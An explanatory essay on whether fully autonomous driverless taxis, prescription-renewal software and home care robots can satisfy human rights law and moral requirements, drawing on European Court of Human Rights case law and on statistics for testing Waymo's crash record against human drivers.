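# Whether Fully Autonomous AI Systems in Traffic, Medicine and Homes Can Meet Human Rights and Moral Requirements

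## What fully autonomous systems are and what is asked of them

A fully autonomous system is a machine or program that makes and carries out decisions within its task without a person approving or continuously monitoring them. A thermostat fits this definition but raises no difficult moral questions. The hard cases are systems whose everyday decisions can injure or kill: driverless cars, medical software that acts without a clinician, and robots that look after people in private homes. Some driverless cars already carry paying passengers, so anyone judging these systems is judging real products, each used in a particular place for a particular job.

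### Three cases

A driverless taxi's cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) send data to its computers many times a second, and the software compares their readings with a detailed stored map. It labels the objects around the car, predicts where each will move, and chooses a path and a speed. This includes choosing whether to wait for a cyclist and how much room to leave beside a parked van whose door might open. The software then steers, brakes or accelerates. Nobody reviews these choices beforehand, and at city speeds there would be no time to do so.

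In medicine, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes software from Doctronic, a health technology company, that renews existing prescriptions. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks Surescripts, an American network that carries prescription records, for a more recent prescription. The patient then answers questions about whether the drug is working, what else they take, and any side effects, allergies, recent illness and overdue laboratory tests. Based on the records and answers, the software either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days and sends it straight to the pharmacy, or passes the case to a physician. The drug list attached to the agreement included the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and a missed interaction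 with a blood thinner can cause a serious bleed.

Home robots vary more. A robot that lifts a frail older person out of bed uses cameras and force sensors to measure the person's position and weight. Its software decides where to place the arms, how fast to raise them and when to stop, and its motors carry out the lift. A robot that only monitors a person has to use images and sound to tell a fall from harmless movements such as kneeling to look for a slipper. It may speak to the person, phone a relative, call an ambulance or do nothing. Doing nothing can be the most dangerous response, because a person who cannot get up may lie there for hours.

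### Who approves and who monitors

A system is fully autonomous for a given task if no one has to approve its decisions before they take effect and no one has to watch it throughout, ready to step in.

Autonomy therefore depends on how the software is supervised as much as on the software itself. Under the Utah agreement, physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before they reach the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision afterwards, and from then on they sample 5 to 10 percent a month. The same program could handle patients 250 and 251, but only patient 251 would receive a fully autonomous decision. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presents the program as a trial of autonomous AI. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot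 program in Utah* reports that seven months into the partnership, the program was still in the first phase, so it was not yet autonomous, though it might become so.

Naming a human on the paperwork does not by itself mean that a person has approved a system's decision. The Utah Department of Commerce agreed not to take action against a clinician who relies on the software and serves as the named prescriber without direct contact with the patient. That clinician does not approve the individual renewals. A fully autonomous system can still be subject to considerable human oversight, meaning any arrangement in which a person can check, correct or stop its decisions. A Utah patient can ask for a physician at any point, and a pharmacist who has concerns about a renewal can send it to one.

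For cars there is a standard vocabulary. SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into six levels.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over if something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person, perhaps with warnings or brief emergency help | Person | Person |
| 1 | Person, with help in either steering or speed | Person | Person |
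| 2 | System does both | Person | Person |
| 3 | System, within set conditions | System | Person, on request |
| 4 | System, within set conditions | System | System |
| 5 | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

Level 3 is not full autonomy because someone in the car must stay ready to take the wheel. A level 4 car does not rely on that backup. If a sensor fails or the weather turns bad, the car itself must reach a safe state, often by pulling over and stopping. The manufacturer claims this ability only within the car's operating conditions, which are the places, times and weather in which it is designed and legally permitted to drive alone. The same idea applies in medicine and homes, where the conditions can also specify patients or tasks. A level 5 car has no such limits and must cope with any road and any weather that an ordinarily skilled human driver could manage.

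The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* reserves "fully autonomous" for level 5. This common usage would exclude Waymo's taxis, which run in several American cities with nobody at the wheel but keep to defined service areas. Judged by who approves and monitors the driving, level 4 already qualifies. The difference between the levels still matters a great deal when judging a car, because a level 4 claim covers only specified conditions, such as certain streets and weather. Testers can try the car in those conditions and check whether it detects when it is about to leave them. It is hard to see what finite set of trials would establish a level 5 claim, which has no such limits.

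Driverless taxis can request remote assistance, which means advice or instructions from a person elsewhere. A car that meets an odd arrangement of traffic cones may send an image to a support centre and request advice on which lane is open. The person answers, and the car continues to steer, brake and watch for pedestrians. The car remains autonomous because that person neither monitors the whole trip nor approves its ordinary choices. In remote driving, by contrast, a person elsewhere works the steering and brakes in real time, and the car is not driving itself while this happens. A rough test for telling assistance from driving is whether the car could still bring itself safely to a stop if the connection failed. If it couldn't, the remote person is acting as its driver. The distinction is less clear when cars request help so often that staff are in effect supervising them, so an operator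 that wants to call its cars autonomous should publish how often they make such requests.

Medicine has no scale of autonomy as settled as the one for driving. Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed six levels for surgical robots in 2017, much like the driving levels, and the American Medical Association's billing codes divide software into assistive, augmentative and autonomous. Neither scheme determines what may be put on the market. The US Food and Drug Administration classifies medical devices by risk, and Utah wrote its own three phases into a contract. For homes, the 2014 version of the international safety standard for personal care robots groups machines by what they do (carry a person, support a person's movement, fetch things) and does not rank them by how independently they work.

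Part of the reason is probably that driving is one job with the same few subtasks on every trip, while medicine is thousands of jobs. Doctronic's software may renew a prescription but may not start one, change a dose or handle controlled substances, so a patient would learn very little from a single number for how autonomous it is. Outside traffic, a judge has to assess each function separately, asking who approves it, who monitors it and what its limits are.

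### Two meanings of autonomy

So far, autonomy has meant acting without supervision, or technical autonomy. Philosophers usually mean moral autonomy, which is far more demanding and requires governing oneself by reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats technical autonomy as a matter of degree, always relative to human control, and moral autonomy as the basis of responsibility and personhood. It adds that whoever is responsible must be autonomous, but a system can have a lot of technical autonomy without being responsible for anything.

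Wheeler's *Autonomy* begins its account of the demanding sense with three measures that the philosopher Margaret Boden proposed: how far an agent's own past experience has shaped its behaviour, how far the mechanisms behind that behaviour arose from within rather than from a designer, and how far the agent can reflect on those mechanisms and change them. All are matters of degree, and in principle a machine could score on each. Wheeler thinks a fully autonomous agent must also arrive at its own life-plan and revise it as it learns. A driverless taxi has no such plan, since its passenger chooses the destination and its manufacturer chose nearly everything else. Wheeler puts self-driving cars in a milder class, systems to which people cede control within one domain, and argues that this class may well be the more pressing worry.

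Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, criticize AI researchers for tending to equate autonomy with independence from people. By that definition, a care robot would be autonomous even if it cooked its owner's cat for dinner. Hooker and Kim argue instead that an agent acts autonomously only if its reasons can explain what it does, and that reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent. Since they see ethical principles as simply conditions that reasons must meet to be coherent, they conclude that an autonomous action cannot be unethical. For example, if everyone lied when it was convenient, nobody would believe the lies and lying would no longer work, so the liar's reason is incoherent.

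The argument depends most on its third step, which many philosophers would reject. A swindler can have perfectly coherent reasons for cheating people. The argument also implies that people who do wrong are not really acting, which is hard to reconcile with the habit of blaming them for what they did. Even if the argument succeeds, it offers no reassurance about a driverless taxi, because Hooker and Kim do not claim that any existing machine is autonomous in their sense. Until a machine is, they would apply the ethical tests to its designer.

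An argument goes wrong when it uses "autonomous" in one sense in its premise and the other in its conclusion. "The car is autonomous, so the car is to blame" moves from technical to moral autonomy and draws attention away from the manufacturer. It is equally wrong to argue that because no car governs itself by reasons, some person must have decided what the car did. Engineers shaped its general behaviour months earlier, but none of them chose to brake late for this particular pedestrian. Demands for explanation can blur the same distinction. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that asking an AI system to explain its reasoning, as one would ask a person, presupposes more moral autonomy than anyone now attributes to such systems.

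### Rights and moral requirements

The demands people may make of these machines also come in two forms, human rights and moral requirements. Human rights are legal claims that a person holds mainly against a state. Treaties and constitutions set them out, and courts can enforce many of them. If a lifting robot drops a woman and breaks her hip, its manufacturer has not normally violated a human rights treaty, since only states are parties to such treaties. The state may have violated one if it allowed such machines into homes without any safety rules. Lawyers use the term "positive obligation" for a state's duty to take active steps to protect a right.

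Moral requirements apply to more parties than human rights obligations do. They apply to the manufacturer, the engineer who approved the grip sensor, the hospital that discharged the woman into the robot's care, and the son who bought the robot so he could visit less often. They hold whether or not any court could enforce them, and people disagree about them far more. Four kinds of moral requirement recur in arguments about autonomous systems, and they can conflict with one another.

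One demand is that a system should produce good outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the toll of human driving at roughly a million deaths a year, so there is a serious moral case for a car that crashes less often. In medicine, the hoped-for gain is often better access to care. Doctronic's proposal to Utah reported that all but five of the state's counties were short of primary care physicians in at least some areas. To someone who cares only about outcomes, the other demands matter only insofar as they affect how many people are helped or harmed.

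Most people also accept limits on how anyone may be treated, even for a good result. Hooker and Kim give two examples that apply well to home robots. A robot companion that pulls you out of the path of a car you hadn't seen respects your choice, since you meant to cross only if the road was clear. A robot that locks you in a closet to stop you from falsifying your tax return does not, because it also stops you from doing things you are entitled to do. Consent matters too, and it varies by domain. Doctronic's patients agree to take part, whereas pedestrians never agreed to share the street with driverless taxis.

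Some people also hold that certain decisions should be made only by a being that understands the reasons for and against them. They are asking for moral agency, the capacity to understand moral reasons, act on them and be answerable for doing so. The philosopher James Moor, whose scheme the Stanford entry reports, distinguished machines with built-in safe behaviour, such as a reliable autopilot, from full ethical agents, such as an average adult human, which can make explicit moral judgments and justify them. A driverless taxi belongs in the first group. Whether this counts against it depends on which decisions require a full ethical agent, and braking for a red light does not seem to require one.

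The last requirement is that someone must answer for harm. Compensation alone is not enough, since an insurer can pay a widow without anyone explaining or apologising for her husband's death. Some philosophers fear a responsibility gap, where a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. According to the Stanford entry, others reply that nobody assumes someone is responsible for every event, and that distributing risk fairly may matter more.

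### The order of the tests

The order in which a judge considers these demands affects the answer. Rights come first because they set what a state must secure regardless of the balance of benefits. Safety comes next because a system that does more harm than the people it replaces fails on almost any moral view, so there is little point in arguing about its agency. The judge then asks who bears the remaining risk and whether they are the people who benefit, since a system can be safe on average and still distribute risk unfairly. The question of whether a person must decide anyway arises only for a system that passes both of these tests, and even an excellent safety record might not be enough to settle it. If a person must decide or supervise, the judge has to find out whether that person improves the result or only approves it. Some harm will still occur, so the judge finally asks who is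 morally responsible for it and who compensates the injured.

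## Finding which human rights apply and who must secure them

### How a right reaches a company's machine

Since only states are parties to human rights treaties, a pedestrian injured by a driverless taxi would have to bring her human rights complaint against the state that allowed the taxi on the road. Lawyers usually divide a state's duties into three. It must respect rights by not violating them itself, protect them by stopping others from infringing them, and fulfil them by providing what people need to enjoy them, such as clinics.

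The state's responsibility therefore depends on who runs the machine. If the police use the cameras on a driverless patrol car to follow a journalist, the state itself is interfering with her rights. If a company's lifting robot drops a woman, the state is responsible only for how well it protected her, and the manufacturer is answerable under ordinary national law, through licences, product safety rules, criminal law and claims for compensation.

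The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) address companies directly. They cover the state's duty to protect human rights, companies' responsibility to respect them, and access to a remedy for people harmed by companies. Under the principles, a company should look for ways its products could damage people's rights, prevent or reduce the damage, check whether its measures worked and report on what it did. For the maker of a lifting robot, this would mean finding out how well the robot works for people with tremors, amputations or dementia before selling it to them.

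The principles are not a treaty, and no court enforces them. Shany (2025), in *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, calls the present framework for business "arguably, under-effective". He reports that some major AI companies have only very general human rights policies, which do not specify which rights apply to which products, and that these companies tend not to offer independent complaints mechanisms. Such a policy is weak evidence that a product is acceptable. The rules a state imposes on the company, and the state's record of enforcing them, are much better evidence.

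Which treaty applies depends on where the machine operates. The European Convention on Human Rights binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the European Union, and people can bring complaints against those states to the European Court of Human Rights. The United States is not a party, so neither Waymo's American passengers nor Doctronic's patients in Utah could rely on it. The Convention is still the best treaty for analysing the problem, because the Court has spent decades deciding what duties states have towards people who die on roads and in hospitals.

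### The right to life

Under Article 2 of the Convention, states may not kill intentionally outside narrow exceptions, and they must protect everyone's life by law. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), which the Court's registry prepares and which does not bind the judges, divides this positive obligation into providing a regulatory framework and taking preventive operational measures. States must also hold an effective inquiry after a death. These duties cover any activity, public or private, in which life may be at stake, but they do not guarantee absolute safety. The Court has applied them to trains, playgrounds, building sites and deep-sea diving.

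None of the judgments below involved an autonomous machine. Applying them to one is an argument by analogy, and the Court could decide differently.

On 28 April 1993, methane exploded at a municipal rubbish tip in Istanbul, and 39 people living in the unauthorised slum beside it died. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that the authorities knew or ought to have known of the danger, but had neither dealt with it nor told the residents. It also found that the Turkish courts had responded inadequately to the deaths.

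A state's primary duty, according to *Oneryildiz v Turkey*, is to have laws and an administration that effectively deter threats to life. For dangerous industrial activities, the Court requires rules that fit the special features of the activity and govern its licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision. The rules must oblige everyone concerned to take practical safety measures. The public has a right to information, and there must be procedures for finding technical shortcomings and errors by those responsible at different levels.

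Under this list, a state could not regulate driverless taxis only through a traffic code written for human drivers, since such a code cannot reveal that a camera system misses pedestrians at dusk. A state would need to license the cars for stated operating conditions, keep supervising them after launch and publish what it learns about crashes. It would also need a rule for software updates, because one update can change the behavior of a whole fleet overnight.

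It is uncertain whether the Court would class a driverless taxi with a methane-filled tip. It regards industrial activities as dangerous by their very nature, but on road safety it has asked more loosely for a suitable set of preventive measures that work in practice to reduce accidents. The practical difference may be small. According to the Court's guide, a state that authorises a dangerous activity must use rules and sufficient control to reduce the risk to "a reasonable minimum". If someone dies anyway, the state is in breach only if the rules or the control were insufficient, not merely because someone was negligent or a series of unlucky events occurred. A single death therefore does not show that a state was wrong to license a system.

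**Preventive measures.** Article 2 requires states to enforce their safety rules as well as adopt them. In *Smiljanić v. Croatia* (2021), a repeat offender had caused a fatal collision while driving drunk, and the European Court of Human Rights found a violation because the authorities had failed to take appropriate steps to deter or stop him. A similar failure would occur if a regulator received reports that a driverless taxi fleet kept running red lights but took no action against its permit. The state would arguably have less excuse than Croatia had, since it can suspend one operator far more easily than it can watch every drunk driver.

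In cases about criminal attacks, the Court asks whether the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to life and failed to take reasonable steps within their powers. It tries not to use hindsight, and a state does not breach its duty just because a sensible measure failed. A similar test for machines would depend largely on what "ought to have known" means. In *Oneryildiz v Turkey* the judges said that public authorities are often the only ones with enough knowledge to establish what caused an accident like the one in that case. The operator of a driverless taxi has most of that knowledge in its logs. A state that never requires operators to report crashes and near misses can hardly excuse itself afterwards by saying it did not know of the risk.

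**An inquiry after the harm.** In 2004 a car hit the back of the one carrying Nicolae Virgiliu Tănase, a Romanian judge, and pushed it into a parked military lorry. He survived with severe injuries. *Applicable Articles of the European Convention on Human Rights* recounts that the criminal case went through three rounds over eight years and ended with no charges against the other two drivers. The European Court of Human Rights nevertheless found no violation of Article 2, by 13 votes to 4. According to the case note *Archiving the case after thorough proceedings and full examination*, the inquiries had been thorough and Tănase had had full access to them.

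The Court held in this case that Article 2 protects a survivor if the activity was dangerous by its very nature and put life at real and imminent risk, or if the injuries were seriously life-threatening. After an accident, the authorities must start an investigation without waiting for the family to complain. If it establishes that nobody inflicted the injury intentionally, access to a civil court is normally enough. A criminal investigation is necessary in exceptional cases, for instance when the negligence went beyond an error of judgment or carelessness. This might well apply to a company that knowingly kept a dangerous software version on the road.

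Under *Tănase*, Article 2 gives a victim the right to a proper inquiry but doesn't guarantee that anyone will be found at fault, which is awkward for people who fear a responsibility gap. An inquiry that closely examines the sensor data, the software and the operator's decisions can satisfy Article 2 even if it finds nobody at fault. An inquiry that never gets the data could not. Delay can also make an inquiry inadequate. In *Sakvarelidze v. Georgia* (2020), an investigation into a fatal road crash dragged on until it was too late to prosecute the driver, and the European Court of Human Rights found it ineffective. A state that lets a manufacturer argue for years over access to its logs risks the same finding.

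*Tănase* also narrowed the duty to investigate under Article 3 of the Convention, which bans torture and inhuman treatment. *Grand Chamber limits the scope of Article 3 for non-state ill-treatment* (Bürli, 2019) describes the judgment as a change of course, because the duty now covers ill-treatment by private parties only if they inflicted it intentionally. Someone whom a care robot injures by accident, but not badly enough for Article 2 to apply, therefore cannot rely on that duty.

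**Medical care.** *Lopes de Sousa Fernandes v. Portugal* (2017) concerned a man who died after a series of hospital treatments, including for meningitis. His widow blamed medical negligence. The Court found that Portugal had mishandled the proceedings after his death but had not breached its duty to protect his life. States must have rules that require hospitals, including private ones, to adopt measures that protect patients, and must supervise and enforce those rules. If they do, a doctor's error of judgment or poor coordination between professionals does not make the state responsible. A defect in the rules makes the state responsible only if it harmed the patient.

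The threshold is high. In a partly dissenting opinion that Lexploria reproduces, one judge thought the threshold was too high in this case, relying on the principle that Article 2 must protect people practically and effectively.

The Court's distinction between a doctor's slip and a failure of the system is harder to apply when a program takes the doctor's place. A physician who overlooks a drug interaction harms one patient, but software like Doctronic's that missed the same interaction would repeat the mistake for every patient who takes that combination, until somebody noticed. If the regulator had approved the program without testing for common interactions, or had left it running after several reports of the mistake, any resulting deaths would look like a failure of regulation. A single unforeseeable error in a well-tested program would still look like a doctor's slip.

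The inquiry rules also differ for medical deaths. When relatives allege negligence, the state's duty to investigate may arise only once they start proceedings, and they may not know that software made the decision. The experts must be independent of those involved, so an inquiry could not rest on testimony from the manufacturer's engineers. The Court also wants medical cases examined promptly so that hospitals can avoid repeating the error, which is more urgent when the software is still in use on patients.

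### Health, private life, equality and independent living

Most encounters with autonomous systems do not threaten anyone's life, so other rights matter more in those cases. The European Convention protects private life and prohibits discrimination. The rights to health and independent living come mainly from UN treaties, which expert committees monitor. States may fulfil the right to health progressively, as their resources allow, so this right rarely entitles a patient to a particular treatment.

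The right to health is a right to the highest attainable standard of physical and mental health. A health service would breach it by closing a rural clinic and leaving patients with prescription software that a third of them cannot use because they have no smartphone or cannot read the questions. The same software would advance the right if a patient whose nearest doctor had no appointments for six weeks could use it to renew a blood-pressure prescription the day it ran out.

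The cameras on driverless cars threaten private life. Herke and Perkumienė (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and human rights, with special reference to self-driving vehicles*, point out that someone could follow a person across a city by combining footage from many cars, even if each car recorded only a short stretch of the journey. A state that let its police search such footage without legal limits or a court's permission would violate Article 8, which protects private and family life.

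But human drivers watch people too. Herke and Perkumienė retell the story of an Uber driver in Dallas who realised her passenger was on his way to see his mistress. She drove them both back to his family's house and posted a video about it, which people downloaded 8.3 million times in five days. A driverless taxi that recorded nothing inside the cabin, or deleted the recording after each trip, would give passengers more privacy than they have now.

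A self-driving car's average safety record can hide unequal risks. Suppose its software recognises adults on foot reliably but is slower to recognise people in wheelchairs. Its average record could still be excellent, because wheelchair users make up a small share of pedestrians. If a state licensed the car on that average alone, it would expose wheelchair users to a danger it had not checked for, and they could complain of discrimination. Used as taxis, the same cars could also end a familiar form of discrimination if they picked up every blind passenger whom human drivers would have refused because of a guide dog.

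The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives disabled people a right to live in the community, with access to support at home, including personal assistance. A robot that lets a man with a spinal injury get up at six to go fishing, instead of waiting for a carer at nine, serves the treaty's purpose. But if the local authority then withdrew his human assistant and the robot did not help him outside his home, he would have no way of taking part in the community. Older people in care raise related questions, though no equivalent UN treaty protects them.

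Shany notes that people may use these rights to demand AI as well as to resist it. If a system meets a higher standard than human staff, patients and disabled people may have good reason to insist on it. Human rights therefore may not always favour keeping a person in charge.

### What European institutions have said about autonomous systems

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, made up of members of national parliaments, considered driverless cars in 2020. Its resolutions carry political weight but do not bind states. *Legal aspects of "autonomous" vehicles* (Altunyaldiz, 2020) contains the legal committee's report and draft resolution. The draft describes the cars as AI-controlled robots in charge of "fast-moving projectiles". It calls, as a starting point, for regulation that fully respects the right to life, including the positive obligation to prevent foreseeable and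 avoidable threats.

The committee wanted member states to bring their criminal and civil law on autonomous vehicles into line with human rights standards. It called on the UN working party that drafts technical rules for such vehicles to carry out a human rights impact assessment. It warned of a responsibility gap in criminal law, and that buyers' preference for their own safety might push manufacturers towards designs that are worse for everyone else. Governments might have to standardise the ethical choices built into the software. The committee did not ask for a ban, and it expected legislatures to weigh the number of accident victims against an efficient flow of traffic.

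Parts of the report are out of date. It repeated a forecast that automated shuttles and buses would not be available until 2030, even within defined urban conditions, but Waymo's taxis already operate in such conditions. The report's legal argument does not depend on this forecast.

The Council of Europe went on to draft a treaty on AI in general, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which opened for signature on 5 September 2024. It was still not in force in autumn 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification, which the European Union deposited on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them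 from Council of Europe member states. The Union is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards those three.

Even if the treaty were in force, a driverless taxi firm could face quite different duties in two countries that had both accepted it. Each party must address the risks of private companies' AI, but it can choose whether to apply the treaty's principles to those companies or take other appropriate measures. Norway chose to apply the principles, while Ukraine chose other measures. The European Union will apply the principles through its AI Act.

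*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business publication Portfolio, discusses why governments sign the treaty and then hesitate to ratify it. Ratification can require a vote in parliament and new domestic law. It would also set up a conference of the parties, which would monitor states and shape common expectations but could not impose sanctions. Until they ratify, signatories need only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. For now, someone assessing a particular machine in Europe will learn far more from the case law on Article 2 than from the treaty.

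### Does human rights law forbid autonomy, or require it?

The sources above do not support a general ban on machines that can kill and whose decisions nobody approves. Article 2 forbids intentional killing, but if a driverless taxi fails to see a cyclist, neither the taxi nor its manufacturer has killed anyone intentionally. The positive obligations concern rules, supervision and inquiries, and states have wide discretion over how to meet them, known as the margin of appreciation. The Assembly's committee and the drafters of the Framework Convention both set out to regulate AI. European data protection law restricts some fully automated decisions about people, but it does not generally prohibit machines from acting alone. Shany, who favours new rights, argues that existing law does not fully capture AI's "lack of humanity", an argument that would make little sense if that law already prohibited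 autonomy.

Shany warns that long supply chains and unpredictable software can make it difficult to identify a responsible person, and that this may erode the right to an effective remedy. If a system were so opaque that no investigator could establish why it killed someone, a state that licensed it would struggle to hold the inquiry Article 2 requires. That is a reason to refuse such a system a licence, but not to refuse every autonomous system. A car that records its sensor readings and planned path can leave investigators with better evidence than a driver who remembers only the impact. The records may not explain why the software labelled a cyclist as a shadow, but they can show that it did and when.

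A law that ordered cars to kill one identifiable group of road users to save another would come much closer to intentional killing than an ordinary braking error does. That would be an objection to the instruction, which a manufacturer could remove without making the car less autonomous.

The opposite claim is that a state could violate the right to life by keeping a safer system off the road. More than 25,000 people were killed on EU roads in 2018, according to Altunyaldiz. Under *Smiljanić*, states must have measures that minimise the number of accidents. If driverless cars would clearly prevent many such deaths, a government that banned them to protect taxi drivers' jobs would be accepting deaths it could foresee and avoid. Shany adds the little-used right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, which could support a similar claim in medicine.

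The main obstacle is *Hristozov and Others v. Bulgaria* (2012), in which patients with terminal cancer wanted an experimental drug that Bulgaria had not authorised. The Court accepted the rules that denied them the drug, and held that Article 2 does not oblige states to regulate access to unauthorised medicines in any particular way. If dying patients could not compel access to a drug, a commuter is unlikely to compel access to a safer taxi. A government can also argue that it is reducing deaths by other means, such as lower speed limits and more breath tests, and the Court normally leaves that choice to states.

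*Hristozov* does not settle every case, because the drug was unproven. The claim would be stronger against a state that had good evidence of a large safety gain in its own operating conditions and gave no serious reason for refusing the system. It would be stronger still if a public health service offered an autonomous diagnostic system to most of the population but withheld it from one region, because the Court has accepted that a state may breach Article 2 if it puts someone's life at risk by denying them care it has undertaken to provide to the population generally. No judgment yet requires a state to admit an autonomous system. A duty to examine the safety evidence fits the case law better. When the Court reviews how a state handled a danger, it considers whether the authorities made appropriate investigations and studies, so a state that refuses to look at the evidence is in a weaker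 position than one that studies it before refusing the system.

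## Testing whether driverless cars are safe enough

Before licensing a driverless taxi fleet, a regulator needs to know how many crashes the fleet had and how many miles it drove, along with the same figures for human drivers. Dividing crashes by miles gives a crash rate for each group, and the two rates can then be compared. Most disagreements about the result come from choices about which human drivers to compare the fleet with and which crashes to count.

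### Choosing the drivers and the crashes

Evaluators measure a driverless car's safety against a comparator, which is the performance of a chosen group of human drivers. The easiest comparator to use is the average for everyone who drives in the same area, because police crash records and official traffic estimates provide the necessary figures. A city can use it to see what would change if driverless taxis replaced some of its current traffic. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) warn in *Rise of the machines* that a car can beat this average without being "safe", because the average includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers.

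A sober, attentive driver sets a higher standard, but nobody can calculate that driver's crash rate directly because nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive. Waymo therefore uses simulation to compare its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is looking at the danger. Its researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with the software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Waymo built both the software and the test, so these results are weaker evidence than miles on real roads.

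The choice between these comparators can change whether a driverless car counts as safe enough. Suppose, for illustration, that impaired and distracted people drive a tenth of all miles and have half of all crashes. Everyone else would then have half the crashes over nine-tenths of the miles, which is about 56 percent of the average crash rate. A driverless car that crashed at 70 percent of the average rate would be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than the careful one.

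The human drivers used for comparison should also be driving on the same roads as the driverless cars. Waymo advises against a national benchmark because crash rates vary so much by location, with dense districts usually having more crashes than quiet ones. Ideally the comparison would also match the time of day, since driving late at night is riskier, but the official traffic figures are annual averages.

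Choosing which crashes to count involves a trade-off. Minor crashes are common enough that a fleet's crash rate can be measured quickly, but companies and human drivers report them very differently. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required operators of automated cars to report their crashes. Until June 2025 this included almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. Human drivers fail to report more than half of their crashes to the police, including about a third of those that injure someone. Deaths rarely go unreported, but they are so uncommon that a fleet must drive an enormous distance before its death rate can be measured. Counting crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags is a compromise between counting minor crashes and counting only deaths.

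Comparing driverless cars with human drivers can mislead if one rate counts crashes and the other counts crashed vehicles. Waymo gives the American totals for 2022 as 5.9 million police-reported crashes, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. An operator counts every crash that involves one of its cars, so 3.3 is the fair benchmark. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a human baseline of about 2.1 crashes per million miles, which counts each crash once, however many vehicles were involved. Against that baseline, a fleet that crashed exactly as often as people do would look more than 50 percent worse.

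### How many miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety*, RAND researchers Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far a driverless fleet must drive without a death to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. They used a US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the human rate.

If deaths occur independently and at a constant rate *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). This is the Poisson formula, which statisticians commonly use for rare events. For a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers, *r* is 0.0000000109. The tester wants the chance of a clean record from such a fleet to be only 5 percent, so that luck becomes a poor explanation for it. Setting e^(−*rn*) equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives:

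*n* = −ln(0.05) / *r* = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

To show with 95 percent confidence that a driverless fleet is no deadlier than human drivers, the fleet must drive so far without a death that a deadlier one would have less than a 5 percent chance of doing the same. The distance depends on the human death rate. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* puts that rate between about 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, which would make the distance 272 million miles at the lower rate and 214 million at the higher.

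If someone dies during the test, the miles already driven still count, but the fleet must drive more miles in total. The total must be large enough that a fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have only a 5 percent chance of so few deaths.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed, at 1.09 deaths per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

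Measuring the death rate precisely takes far longer. The margin of error after *k* deaths is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of *k*, so an estimate within 20 percent requires about 96 deaths. At the human drivers' death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles. Nobody would want a regulator to wait for 96 deaths, so testers rely on injuries and assume that deaths fall with them. That assumption is reasonable but not certain, because a car could avoid most ordinary collisions and still have a rare fault that appears only at high speed.

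The calculation also assumes that the driver stays the same, but an operator changes its software many times over 275 million miles. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse. The pooled record can't show that this month's version is as safe as last year's.

### The Waymo results

Nearly all the useful crash rates for driverless cars are Waymo's, because its American competitors publish little or none of their driverless mileage. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares their crash rates with those of human drivers of passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. It reports 82 percent fewer crashes with any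 injury, 82 percent fewer with an airbag deployment, and 95 percent fewer with a serious injury or death.

The 95 percent reduction in serious crashes is based on few events. Waymo counts 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, or about 3 instead of 58. The 95 percent confidence interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 85 to 99 percent, which would be a large gain even at the low end.

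Waymo pays for this research, and its staff chose the methods. But those methods have gone through peer review at journals, and anyone can download the mileage and crash lists and repeat the calculations.

Teoh and colleagues took the crash reports that companies had sent to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024 and removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and crashes in which a person was driving. This left 736 crashes. The three researchers then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22 percent. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, paid for the study, which is still a preprint.

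Of those crashes, 64 involved a driverless Waymo in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles or Austin, over 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways, had about 900,000 police-reported crash involvements over 222 billion miles. The rates were 1.28 and 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent interval of 60 to 75 percent. Even if the reduction were only 60 percent, Waymo's rate would be lower than that of the careful drivers in the illustration above.

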